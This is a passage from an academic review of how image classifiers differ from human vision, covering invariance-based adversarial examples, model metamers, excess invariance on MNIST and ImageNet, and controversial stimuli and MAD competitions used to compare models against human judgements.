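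Borji (2022), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual attack and looked for a large change that leaves the network's answer as it was. With m as the smallest change allowed, the problem becomes

minimise L(F(x + δ), correct label), subject to ‖δ‖ ≥ m and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

The search takes steps that lower the network's error instead of raising it, so the picture moves away from the original photograph while the evidence for the photograph's label grows. If people can no longer name the result, it is a case of excess invariance. A model metamer can be one too, but it has to preserve the network's activations, while this search only has to preserve the network's answer. If the change is large enough to wipe out the photograph, the result is in effect a fooling image whose target is the photograph's own label.

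Borji's first algorithm didn't enforce the lower limit. It moved every pixel value by a fixed amount at each step and pulled back anything that had gone further than that from the original, so later steps could undo earlier ones. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, a longer paper with the same main title, added an outward projection. It does the opposite of the projection in PGD, pushing a change out when it is too small:

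if ‖δ‖₂ < m, replace δ with m · δ / ‖δ‖₂

For a picture with two values that have changed by 0.3 and 0.4, the L2 size of the change is 0.5. If m is 1, the projection doubles both changes to 0.6 and 0.8, which keeps the direction the same. The next gradient step starts from the resulting picture.

The early work measured only the networks. In 2022, Borji changed the pixel values of MNIST digits by 0.9 on the 0–1 scale, and the classifier still labelled about 75% of them correctly after one step and over 99% after five. Borji compared the 75% with 0% for people, without testing any people.

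Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, extended the idea to 1,000 ImageNet photographs that four networks all classified correctly. They computed the changes using one of these networks, Inception v3. When the changes were below 16 grey levels, Inception v3 still gave nearly all the images their original labels. At 80 grey levels, it did so for between 65% and 91% of them, depending on the version of the algorithm, and one photograph of a dog was now labelled "spider web". As the changes grew, the other three networks came to give fewer than 5% of the images their original labels. The effect therefore depends heavily on the network the images were made for.

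### Five observers and noise of the same size

Borji's 2026 study showed such pictures to people. It used CIFAR-10 photographs and changes computed from a ResNet-18. Five participants chose one of the ten categories or pressed a "cannot tell" button, with no time limit. VGG-11, which was not used to make the pictures, also classified them.

People may fail on these pictures simply because a change of that size hides the object, whatever form it takes. To check this, Borji made a noise control for every picture:

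1. Measure the L2 size of the computed change.
2. Draw random noise, with each value from a bell curve.
3. Scale the noise to the same L2 size.
4. Add it to the original photograph and cut off any values below 0 or above 1.

The last step makes the noise slightly smaller than the change it was matched to. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each observer named correctly. ResNet-18 named 100% of the computed pictures correctly at every size.

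| L2 size | Average change in grey levels | VGG-11, computed change | VGG-11, noise | People, computed change | People, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 12 | 96.5% | 54% | 88% | 81% |
| 5 | 23 | 80% | 20% | 63% | 50% |
| 8 | 37 | 64% | 15% | 37% | 44% |
| 16 | 74 | 48.5% | 14.5% | 8% | 5% |

ResNet-18's score is perfect partly because Borji kept only pictures that still had their original label after the attack. Very few pictures lost their label, though, so this selection makes little difference.

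At the largest size, the gap between ResNet-18 and people is 92 percentage points. As with the fooling images, the ResNet-18 result is white-box, so it is fairer to compare people with VGG-11, which scores about 40 points higher than they do.

People found the noise about as hard as the computed changes. They did slightly better on the computed changes at some sizes and slightly worse at another, but these differences are well within the margin of error, so there is no sign that the attack's changes confuse people more than noise does. A change averaging 74 grey levels obscures most small photographs, yet, surprisingly, ResNet-18's classification stayed the same.

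The 8% is one correct judgement out of 12, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 38%. The top of that range is still far below ResNet-18's 100%, so that gap is clear, but it is much closer to VGG-11's 48.5%. The interval also treats the judgements as independent, although they came from only five people.

Participants could also press "cannot tell", an option the networks didn't have, and did so on 83% of trials at this size. If they had guessed instead, they would probably have got one more picture right, doubling the score to 17%. People named only 85% of the unaltered photographs correctly, because CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide.

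With so little human data, Borji used other networks as stand-ins for people. VGG-11 did much better on the computed changes than on noise, and Borji concluded that a loss of signal doesn't explain the gap. A simpler reading is that the changes add evidence for the right label and that some of this evidence transfers to VGG-11, as perturbations often do between networks. That would make VGG-11 a poor guide to what people can see, which the table also suggests. VGG-11 was right six times as often as people on the computed changes at a size of 16, but less than half as often as people on noise at a size of 5.

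The results also depend on which network is used as the stand-in. Borji tried CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures from the web. On CIFAR-10, noise reduced CLIP's accuracy more than computed changes did, as it had with VGG-11. CLIP was correct on 17% of images with noise and 66% with computed changes at a size of 8. On larger ImageNet photographs, the computed changes reduced its accuracy more, with 33% correct at the largest size compared with 61% for noise. No people took part in the ImageNet test, so it is unclear whether they would find the noise or the computed changes harder there.

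### Why confidence scores miss these images

A common safeguard is to reject any picture that the network classifies with low confidence. Borji tested two scores for doing this. One is the network's highest probability. The other, the energy score, combines all the raw scores as −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₘ)), which is low when at least one of them is high. Borji set each threshold to reject 5% of ordinary photographs, and neither score flagged any of the computed CIFAR-10 pictures.

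The attack lowers the error for the original label, which pushes that label's probability towards 100%, so any detector that flags low confidence will almost inevitably rate the pictures as safer than ordinary photographs. The highest-probability score can still help with other kinds of image. It flagged 53% of a set of house-number photographs, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's categories.

Calibration, a standard check on whether confidence matches accuracy, doesn't help either. ResNet-18 was almost 100% confident and Borji counted it as 100% correct, so its calibration error was about zero. But Borji used the original photograph's label as the right answer, even though people can no longer see the object in the picture. If the right answer were "cannot tell", the error would be much higher.

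A detector based on the network's late activations did much better at first, flagging all the computed pictures. It measures how far a picture's activations lie from those of the training pictures, allowing for how much the training activations normally vary (the Mahalanobis distance). When Borji added this distance to the quantity that the attack minimises, detection fell to zero. ResNet-18 still gave almost every picture its original label, and the changes to the pictures were as large as before.

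The attack also worked on an adversarially trained network that kept 45% accuracy under PGD. At the largest size of change, the network still gave every picture its original label. Resistance to small changes that alter an answer therefore doesn't protect a network against large changes that preserve it. It is unknown whether people would fail to recognise this network's pictures, because the five participants saw only pictures made with the standard ResNet-18. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, perturbations made with adversarially trained networks strongly steered people's answers, so a picture that such a network still labels "dog" after a huge change might look like a dog to people too.

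## Changes that a network ignores and people do not

The last section ended with pictures that a network labeled the same way even after changes had made them unrecognizable to people. This is one form of excess invariance. In a more specific form, people still see a clear object after the change, but a different one. For example, a handwritten 3 is changed into a 5, and the network still labels it a 3.

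### One boundary, two errors

Suppose every picture had two properties, a shape s and a texture t. People call a picture "cat" when s is above 0 and "dog" when it is below, and they ignore texture. A network has learned to answer "cat" whenever s + 4t is above 0. For a picture with s = 1 and t = 0.5, s + 4t is 1 + 2 = 3, so the network answers "cat", as people do.

- If t falls by 1, the score drops to 1 − 2 = −1 and the network answers "dog", while people still see a cat. This is excess sensitivity.
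- If s falls by 2, people see a dog, but the score is −1 + 2 = 1 and the network still answers "cat". This is excess invariance.

The network's boundary is a single tilted line. The tilt puts it too close in the texture direction, where people have no boundary, and too far away in the shape direction, where its distance is 3 instead of 1.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that the same picture can be an example of either error, depending on which picture it was made from. The picture with s = −1 and t = 0.5 looks like a dog, but the network labels it "cat". If it was made by changing the shape of the cat above, it shows excess invariance. If it was made by changing only the texture of a dog with s = −1 and t = 0, which the network labels correctly, it shows excess sensitivity.

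### The same scores from a different picture

A classifier has to ignore a great deal, such as the background and the lighting. To find out whether it also ignores the object, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards. As many numbers come out of it as go in. The classifier uses some of them as its category scores (1,000 for ImageNet) and ignores the rest. They combined two pictures as follows:

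1. Run picture A through the network and keep its category scores.
2. Run picture B through the network and keep all the other numbers.
3. Join A's scores to B's other numbers, and run the network backwards to get a new picture.

The network necessarily gives the new picture the same probabilities as A for all 1,000 categories, but the picture looks almost entirely like B. The network got 29.5% of ImageNet's validation pictures wrong, which is close to VGG-19's 28.7% but worse than ResNet-50's 24.7%. A gradient search produced similar but approximate results on ResNet-152, an ordinary network that can't run backwards. These demonstrations didn't include a formal test on people.

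Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this insensitivity to cross-entropy, the error that training minimises. Cross-entropy falls as the correct label's probability rises, so once a few features are enough to predict the label, using the others reduces it little further. In a toy problem, they trained a network to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. It reached 100% accuracy, yet they could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its answer. A second classifier, trained only on the numbers that the first one ignored, didn't have this weakness, which showed that the network contained the missing information but didn't use it. They propose training such a second classifier alongside the network and penalising the network whenever the label can be predicted from the ignored numbers.

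### Too much resistance to small changes

Adversarial training makes a network ignore changes up to a set size. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, asked what happens when some of those changes alter the object. They count an altered picture as an invariance-based adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

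- the network gives it the same label as the original;
- people give it a different label, and one of the allowed categories, not "unrecognisable";
- the change stays within a pixel budget.

Without a limit on how much the image may change, the test would be trivial, because a researcher could replace a picture of an 8 with one of any other digit that the network already mistakes for an 8.

Their argument for a trade-off begins with the smallest change that makes people see another category:

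ε*(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which people give x + δ a different category from x

A norm that matched human judgement perfectly would place every picture of a goldfinch closer to x, itself a goldfinch, than any picture of something else. No simple norm does. In one ImageNet photograph, Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch with a pineapple at an L2 size of 19, while random noise of the same size left the bird plainly visible. Some harmless changes are therefore larger than ε*, and whoever trains the network has to choose a budget ε on one side or the other:

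- With ε at or below ε*, the training doesn't cover the larger harmless changes, so these may still alter the network's answer.
- With ε above ε*, a network that meets its training target will label the pineapple "goldfinch".

Successful training with a budget above ε* guarantees an error. With a smaller budget an error is possible but not certain, since the network might cope with larger changes for some other reason. The argument therefore shows only that no budget can guarantee that a network avoids both errors. Finding a better distance measure is not an easy solution either, because a perfect measure would already give a perfect classifier. It would be enough to keep one labelled example of each category and give every new picture the label of the nearest example.

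### Redrawing digits within the budget

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, because it was the only dataset on which networks could resist large perturbations. They made their images without using any network. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and changed the original to look more like it, within the budget. They set budgets in both the L-infinity norm and the L0 norm, which is the number of pixels changed. One of the researchers also redrew digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

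Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit gave it the same new label. The researchers then checked how often networks' labels matched the new ones.

| Change | Digits that people relabelled | Standard network agrees with people | Adversarially trained network agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 of 784 pixels | 55% | 80% | 56% |
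| L-infinity of 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| L-infinity of 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The adversarially trained network was trained against L-infinity attacks of size 0.3, so only the middle row is within its limit. That row is based on about 21 digits. The adversarially trained network's score of zero out of 21 is compatible with a true agreement rate of up to 16%, but the standard network's seven out of 21 is still clearly better. Four other robust networks also did worse than the standard network in every row. The pictures weren't fitted to any network, so the comparison doesn't favour one over another.

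Adversarial training worsens excess invariance but isn't its origin, since the standard network disagreed with people on two-thirds of the digits in the middle row. Across networks trained with budgets from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people fell as the budget grew, and even budgets below 0.1 reduced it somewhat. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported that networks trained to resist norm-limited changes were more vulnerable to this kind of example than undefended ones.

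Some networks come with a mathematical proof that no change within a certain limit can alter their answer. One such network had a guaranteed accuracy of at least 87% on MNIST test digits for changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits at that limit, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time and people's labels 63% of the time. On 50 digits redrawn by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. People had agreed on a new label for 88% of these digits. The proof is correct, because the network's answer does stay the same, but it relies on the assumption that the right answer does too.

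According to Tramèr and colleagues, a network can ignore such changes and still score well on ordinary digits by relying on features that are more robust than the object itself. One example in MNIST is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which is a fairly good sign of an 8. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, and a change of 0.4 can raise a black pixel only to 0.4 and lower a white one only to 0.6. The count therefore hardly changes, although changes of that size are enough to turn one digit into another for people. Training on rotated and shifted digits makes such shortcuts less reliable. This training brought the networks closer to people's labels, but networks trained against large perturbations still matched those labels less well than a standard network did.

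All the human labels here are for MNIST, and a change of 0.3 is about 77 grey levels. ImageNet networks are usually trained against changes of 4 or 8 grey levels, so these results don't show that those networks have become too invariant. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that some CIFAR-10 networks have, because they were trained against changes of up to 32 grey levels, and other researchers had turned images of one CIFAR-10 category into another within that limit.

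### How to make a model metamer

Redrawn digits test only a network's final answer. Model metamers can test every stage on the way there. In the study of perception, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. In 2019, Feather, Durango and colleagues, in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, applied the idea to networks for vision and hearing. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, then ran a much larger set of experiments. Their procedure for pictures was:

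1. Choose a photograph and a stage of the network, and record all the activations at that stage as a list A.
2. Start a new image from noise, with every value close to mid-grey.
3. Run this image through the network, record its activations A′ at the same stage, and calculate the normalised distance ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖.
4. Follow the gradient of this distance back to the pixels, and change the image slightly to reduce it.
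5. Repeat for 24,000 steps, halving the maximum step size every 3,000.
6. Check that the activations match far better than those of random pairs of photographs.
7. Check that the network gives the finished image and the photograph the same label.

If A were just (3, 4) and A′ were (3, 3.5), the distance would be 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. Dividing by ‖A‖ makes the distances comparable between stages whose activations differ in size.

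The sixth step is necessary because the search never reaches a perfect match. The researchers calculated three measures of similarity, two correlations and a signal-to-noise ratio, for a million random pairs of training pictures. They kept a metamer only if its match fell outside the range of the random pairs on all three measures.

Each layer of a feedforward network receives only the activations of the one before it, so a match at one stage carries forward to every later stage and to the label. Later stages can't restore a difference that an earlier one removed, so the network's invariance can grow from stage to stage but can't shrink. Activations at stages before the match generally still differ. ResNets also have shortcuts that carry activations around groups of layers. A difference could pass through a shortcut even if the activations matched at a layer inside the group, so the researchers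 matched activations only at stages where all the paths had rejoined.

### Why people name the image

In the classical test, people would look at the photograph and its metamer and say whether the two differ. Feather and colleagues considered this test too strict. People can use anything they see to tell two pictures apart, including a dog's pose or the colour of the grass, while a network trained only to name objects does not need such details and may discard them.

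In a review published by NeurIPS (2019), an anonymous reviewer made a related objection to the 2019 paper, that it compared networks trained on one task with the whole of human perception. Asking people to name the object largely answers this objection, because it gives them the same task as the network. Naming is also a more lenient test than the classical one. If people can't recognise a dog in a metamer of a dog photograph, they can certainly tell the metamer from the photograph, so a network that fails the naming test would also fail the classical one.

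Participants took the test online. On each trial, they saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise mask, and clicked on one of sixteen categories. The images came from 400 photographs. Each person saw each photograph in only one form, either unaltered or as a metamer from one stage of one network, so nobody could recognise a metamer from having seen the original. The analysis included only participants who passed a practice test and got at least 15 of 16 very easy trials right.

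### What people saw in the metamers

The main visual experiment had 22 participants and five networks: AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and CORnet-S. Metamers from the early stages looked much like the photographs, and people named them well. People's accuracy then fell from stage to stage and was close to chance (6.25%) at the last stages, where many metamers look like coloured static. The networks classified their own metamers as accurately as they classified the photographs.

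The human result is more informative than the high network scores, which are guaranteed because the researchers discarded any metamer that failed the label check. With roughly 240 judgements for each stage, the margin of error near chance is about 3 percentage points, so people are unlikely to have recognised many more metamers than their scores suggest. Their wrong answers at the late stages also showed no reliable pattern. If late metamers of dogs had looked vaguely like animals, people should have chosen "cat" or "bear" more often than "truck".

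Feather and colleagues then looked for a type of network that would do better:

- **More training data.** A further 21 participants saw metamers from five networks trained on much larger collections of pictures, including two versions of CLIP. Recognition fell in the same way.
- **No labels.** Self-supervised networks learn to give similar activations to different crops of the same picture, without being told what it shows. Some had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, but recognition was again near chance at the end. This is notable because their training explicitly aims at invariance.
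- **Less reliance on texture.** Training on pictures repainted in the style of various artworks, which makes networks depend more on shape, had no detectable effect on recognition.
- **Adversarial training.** All five adversarially trained networks had more recognisable metamers than standard networks of the same design. Training on random perturbations of equal size didn't have this effect.

People recognised late-stage metamers less well than photographs, even when the metamers came from adversarially trained networks. The forced choice also overstates how well people recognise metamers, since someone who can make out only four legs has a much better chance than one in sixteen of choosing the right animal.

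Adversarial training helped in the metamer test but made networks agree with people less in the test with redrawn digits, because the two tests measure different things. A network can give two pictures the same label while its activations for them differ, which counts as invariance in the digit test but not in the metamer test. The budgets also differed greatly. Feather and colleagues used networks trained with an L2 budget of 3 or an L-infinity budget of 4 or 8 grey levels, too small to redraw most objects. Tramèr and colleagues state that their trade-off implies nothing about a network's inner layers. They cite earlier work in which it was hard to make two pictures that people name differently but that produce similar category scores in a robust network.

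### Invariances peculiar to one network

A network's score on its own metamers is a white-box result. For a fairer comparison, Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to all the other networks. Most of these networks, like people, failed to recognize late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of the visual networks, other networks' average recognition of the metamers had a rank correlation of 0.94 with people's recognition (1 would mean that both ranked the stages identically).

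Other networks failed to recognise the metamers, so much of what a standard network ignores seems to be an accident of its own design and training rather than an invariance that networks share and people lack. Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable to other networks as well as to people, which suggests that it removes some of these peculiarities.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this reading. It confirmed that metamers from the late layers of single networks are unrecognisable, and then generated images that matched several networks at once by switching between the networks every few steps of the search. An image made this way can differ from the original only in ways that all the networks ignore, and the results were easier to recognise.

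People might have peculiar invariances too. If so, a picture that one person's brain treats as equivalent to a dog might look like static to everyone else, and the metamer results would apply to recognition systems in general. Nobody can check this directly, because the search requires access to the activations. *MAME* describes a metamer search steered by people's responses, which may partly get around this problem. Feather and colleagues' main argument against the idea is that changes in training and design greatly reduced the peculiarities in networks, so a recognition system can lack them. That is reasonable, but it shows only that people could lack such invariances.

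### Robust networks and brain-like networks

Robustness and recognisable metamers are different properties, and neither implies the other. A network is robust around a photograph if it gives the right label to every picture that people can't tell from that photograph. It passes the metamer test if people give the right label to every picture that produces the same response in the network as the photograph. A network that labelled every picture "dog" would be perfectly robust on photographs of dogs, but it would fail the metamer test because every picture would be a metamer of those photographs.

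In practice, people tend to recognize the final-stage metamers of more robust networks more often, mostly because adversarially trained networks score higher than standard ones on both measures. Across 26 visual networks, the rank correlation between robustness and recognition was 0.73. Among 25 adversarially trained networks it was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. With so few networks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6, so the two may still be related within this group.

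One modified AlexNet smooths its activations before reducing their resolution, and another begins with filters and noise modelled on the primary visual cortex. The two were equally robust to adversarial perturbations, but people recognised the smoothing network's metamers far more often. This advantage was largest at the intermediate stages and almost disappeared at the final stage.

Metamer scores also differ from brain-prediction scores, which measure how well a network's activations predict neurons' responses to photographs. The five networks in the main experiment had ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on a leading brain-prediction benchmark, and all five failed the metamer test. Across 26 networks, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.10 for the earliest visual area and 0.45 for the IT cortex. The IT correlation was statistically significant on its own, but not after correction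 for testing four areas. The reliability of the two measurements would have allowed an IT correlation as high as 0.92.

One explanation is that brain-prediction scores use ordinary photographs. A stage can produce the right activations for a photograph and still produce the same activations for an image that looks like static. The metamer test also has a limit. Passing it proves little, because a system that only copied its input would pass perfectly without being able to recognise anything. Its only metamer of a photograph would be the photograph itself.

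### The objection that metamers are unnatural images

Late-stage metamers do not resemble anything that people or networks normally see. The mismatch may arise because the search starts from noise, and it may be weak evidence of how either recognises real objects.

Starting the search from noise can't fully explain why people often fail to recognise late-stage metamers. Early-stage metamers start from the same noise and end up looking like the photograph, and those of adversarially trained networks are often recognisable. Noise remains in a late-stage metamer because it no longer affects that stage's response, so removing it wouldn't improve the match. Poor matches don't explain the failure either, because the quality of the match didn't predict whether people recognised the image.

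Feather and colleagues also tried to make the images more natural by adding two penalties to the distance that the search minimises, one for differences between neighbouring pixels and one for extreme values. People recognised the resulting AlexNet metamers more often, but still less often than metamers made without any penalty from an adversarially trained AlexNet. The penalties also interfered with the match. At the strongest smoothness setting, only 2 of 400 metamers from AlexNet's first stage passed the check. The penalty also adds information about natural images that does not come from the network, so if people recognise the picture, the penalty may be the reason.

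Excess invariance also appears in pictures that weren't generated from noise. Jacobsen and colleagues' combined pictures resemble ordinary photographs, and most people agree on what Tramèr and colleagues' digits are. Unlike the metamer experiments, however, the work on combined pictures lacks a controlled test on people, and recognizing digits is a much simpler problem than recognizing objects.

Part of the objection still holds. Many functions fit natural photographs equally well but differ on other images, and training picks one of them. A network could therefore predict people's answers to photographs and still have strange metamers. The search may also find some metamers more easily than others. Feather and colleagues accept that this could distort comparisons between networks, though it can't explain why people fail to recognise the images the search does find.

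An image generator could in principle keep the search close to realistic pictures. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) uses one to build scenes from features of the spots where a viewer looked and of a blurred version of the surroundings. But the method is meant to find scenes that people judge to be the same, so it doesn't test whether people share a network's invariances.

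### Networks since 2023

No published experiment appears to have asked people to name metamers from a vision network released in 2025 or 2026. Recent work has mostly extended the method or tested older designs. For example, *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method to networks that process nodes and links instead of pictures.

The closest recent test on people is in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), which used a gradient-free search to find images that produce equivalent responses in the output units of a ResNet-50. People classified the images from an adversarially trained version better than those from a standard one, and so did other robust networks, but the robust version's invariances were still partly specific to it. Training against L-infinity attacks gave more interpretable images overall than training against L2 attacks. Gaziv and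 colleagues had found the reverse for perturbations meant to steer people towards a chosen category, so the better type of training may depend on which error a researcher wants to reduce.

Because other networks' recognition of a metamer predicts people's so well, Feather and colleagues suggest screening newer networks by testing their metamers on a panel of other networks first and recruiting people only for the promising cases. Outsiders can't use this search method to make metamers for commercial models with secret weights, because every step needs the model's activations and gradients.

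## Images built to set models against each other

A vision scientist choosing a model of human vision needs to know which of several networks differs least from people. To test this, some researchers compute images on which two or more models disagree, and then show those images to people. Ordinary photographs work poorly for this because accurate networks give nearly the same answers to them. A metamer or a fooling image can show that one network differs from people, but not which of several networks differs least.

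### Why ordinary test images aren't enough

*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) compared nine models that classify MNIST digits. The most accurate got 0.24% of the standard test digits wrong, and a small feedforward network got 0.47% wrong. Even if the two never erred on the same digit, they could disagree on at most 0.71% of the digits. An experimenter who showed people 100 of these digits would therefore expect the two models to disagree on fewer than one.

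A more accurate model doesn't necessarily see more like people do. Golan and colleagues give the example of a network that has to tell pets from wild animals. Owners photograph pets with their phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. The network could learn to tell them apart by the type of camera and score very well on such photographs, but people don't recognise animals that way.

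Collecting more images doesn't solve the problem, because the space of possible images is too large to cover. In *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, Wang and Simoncelli (2008) point out that even one sample from each corner region of a space with N dimensions requires 2ᴺ samples. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, that is about 10²³⁶ images, one for every combination of lighter and darker pixels.

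An image on which two models disagree is far more informative. Suppose model A detects a 7 in an image and no 3, while model B detects a 3 and no 7. There are four things a person can report:

- a 7 only, which counts against B;
- a 3 only, which counts against A;
- neither digit, which counts against both;
- both digits, which also counts against both, since each model ruled one of them out.

This test requires only that the models disagree about the image, whereas a test with an ordinary adversarial perturbation assumes that the altered picture still shows the original object. A correct answer on one image can still be weak evidence for a model, because the model can be right for the wrong reasons.

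### Holding one model's score fixed

Wang and Simoncelli developed maximum differentiation (MAD) competition to compare models that give an image a single number, such as its contrast or quality. They explain it with two models of how strongly a bright square stands out from its background. For a square of luminance s on a background of luminance b, the first model predicts that perceived contrast depends on the difference, s − b, and the second that it depends on the ratio, (s − b)/b.

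Suppose the screen can show luminances from 10 to 100, and the starting image has a background of 20 and a square of 40. The difference is 20 and the ratio is 1. The experimenter makes two pairs:

| What stays fixed | First image | Second image | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference, at 20 | 10, 30 | 80, 100 | The ratio falls from 2 to 0.25 |
| Ratio, at 1 | 10, 20 | 50, 100 | The difference rises from 10 to 50 |

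People then pick the image with the higher contrast in each pair. If the ratio model is right, they will almost always choose the first image in the top row, and their choices in the bottom row will split about evenly. A pair that people easily tell apart is evidence against the model that gave both images the same score.

Photographs have too many pixels for an exact solution, so Wang and Simoncelli used a gradient search:

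1. Add random noise to a reference photograph.
2. Calculate the gradients of both models' scores with respect to the pixels, g₁ for the model to hold fixed and g₂ for the other.
3. Remove from g₂ the part that points along g₁, which leaves g₂ − (g₂·g₁ / g₁·g₁) g₁.
4. Take a small step in this direction, then correct any drift in the first model's score.
5. Repeat until the image stops changing, and run the search again in the opposite direction.
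6. Swap the models and start again.

For a picture with two pixels, g₁ might be (1, 1) and g₂ might be (3, 1). Step 3 then gives (1, −1). Brightening the first pixel and darkening the second by the same amount raises the second model's score without changing the first model's.

The two models they compared were mean squared error (MSE) and the structural similarity index (SSIM). MSE is the average squared change per pixel, so it ranks changes exactly as the L2 norm does. SSIM compares small patches of the two pictures:

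SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + k) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + k))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the patches' average brightness, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, σ₁₂ is their covariance, and c and k are small constants. Identical patches score 1. If a patch has an average brightness of 100 grey levels and a standard deviation of 20, brightening it evenly by 20 levels gives an MSE of 400 and an SSIM of about 0.98. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 20 also gives an MSE of about 400, but an SSIM of only about 0.68, because the noise disrupts the pattern within the patch.

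Both models had done well on ordinary tests. Wang and Simoncelli (2005) reported both models' correlations with people's ratings of 779 distorted photographs, in seven groups. The correlations ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for SSIM and from 0.77 to 0.99 for MSE. MSE did slightly better than SSIM on photographs with added noise.

The MAD pairs showed a much larger difference. Five people, including one of the study's authors, compared 200 pairs made from ten photographs and ten levels of starting noise. They had unlimited time and could see the original. At the lowest noise levels they were guessing. At middle and high levels they told apart images with equal MSE much more reliably than images with equal SSIM, so Wang and Simoncelli judged SSIM the better model. SSIM also failed in places. It gave equal scores to one pair even though the damage to one of the pictures was concentrated in a few very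 noticeable spots.

At the highest noise levels, observers disagreed about which of the two pictures with equal SSIM scores looked better. Opposite preferences pull the average towards 50%, which looks like success for SSIM even if everyone can see that the pictures differ. The comparison also used only one kind of starting distortion and very few observers.

A MAD result is easier to interpret when people can tell the two images apart, because the model that scored them equally is then wrong, however the researchers found them. If people can't tell them apart, the search may have stopped too early.

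Later researchers extended the competition to more models. *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (2021) describes a group version in which the models take turns as the defender, whose score stays fixed, and the attacker, whose score varies as much as possible. A model counts as better if it survives more attacks or defeats more defenders. The images can come from a large existing collection, which avoids the gradient search. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) reports a MAD competition between LPIPS, the learned distance described earlier, and a rival measure called LASI.

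### A score for disagreement

A classifier gives a probability for every category, so holding a single number fixed is no longer enough. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) adapted the competition by searching a large collection of unlabelled photographs for those on which two classifiers disagree most. People label only the selected photographs, so the collection can be any size. The method weighs disagreements by meaning, using WordNet, a database of how words relate. A disagreement between "chihuahua" and another breed of dog counts as smaller than one between "chihuahua" and "watermelon".

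Golan and colleagues computed new images instead. They first replaced each network's softmax step with a separate sigmoid for every category, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the category's raw score after adjusting for overconfidence. The resulting probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so a model can detect two digits in an image, or none.

For models A and B and categories a and b, the controversiality score of an image is

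c = min{p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a)}

where p_A(a) is the probability that model A gives to category a. The score is high only if A detects a and not b, and B detects b and not a. Here are two cases, with a = 7 and b = 3:

| | A: 7 | A: 3 | B: 3 | B: 7 | The four terms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The models disagree | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.80 |
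| The models agree on 7 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.05 |

The two "1 −" terms matter because a model can now give high probabilities to both digits. Suppose A gave 0.95 to both 7 and 3, and B gave 0.95 to 3 alone. The minimum of p_A(7) and p_B(3) would be 0.95, but a person who saw only a 3 would disagree with A about the 7 and agree about the 3. The full score is 0.05, because it includes 1 − p_A(3).

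The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels to raise the score, with no limit on how much they change. A plain minimum has a gradient only for the smallest of its four terms, so Golan and colleagues used a smooth approximation that uses all four, and made it sharper in three stages. If the final score was below 0.85, they retried with fresh noise, up to five times, and they accepted only images that scored at least 0.75. Some searches fail, and if two models classified every image identically, no controversial stimulus would exist for them.

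### Nine models of digit reading

The nine digit models differed in how they reached an answer. Most were discriminative, which means they had learned only to map images to labels. They included ordinary feedforward networks, networks with feedback between layers, and two adversarially trained networks. Two models were generative, which means they had learned what images of each digit look like:

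- The "analysis by synthesis" model, or ABS, has a separate network for each digit that can draw versions of that digit from a short list of numbers. Given an image, it searches each network for the list that best accounts for it, and gives the highest score to the digit with the best match.
- A simpler model compares the image's pixels directly with all the stored training images of each digit.

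The ninth model came in between. It was the capsule network, the most accurate discriminative model, changed so that its answer depended on how well it could redraw the image as each digit.

Nine models make 36 pairs, and the two models in a pair can be assigned different target digits in 90 ways. Golan and colleagues chose 20 images per pair, so that each digit was the target twice for each of the two models. They added 100 ordinary MNIST digits to these 720 controversial images and showed all 820 to 30 people online.

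Participants rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. They could give several digits a high rating or rate them all at zero. These ratings give much more information than a forced choice. Each of the 30 participants gave 8,200 ratings. A model's score was the correlation between its 8,200 probabilities and each participant's ratings, averaged over participants.

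| Model | Ordinary digits | Controversial images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS (generative) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Capsule network, answer from redrawing | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Comparison with stored digits (generative) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
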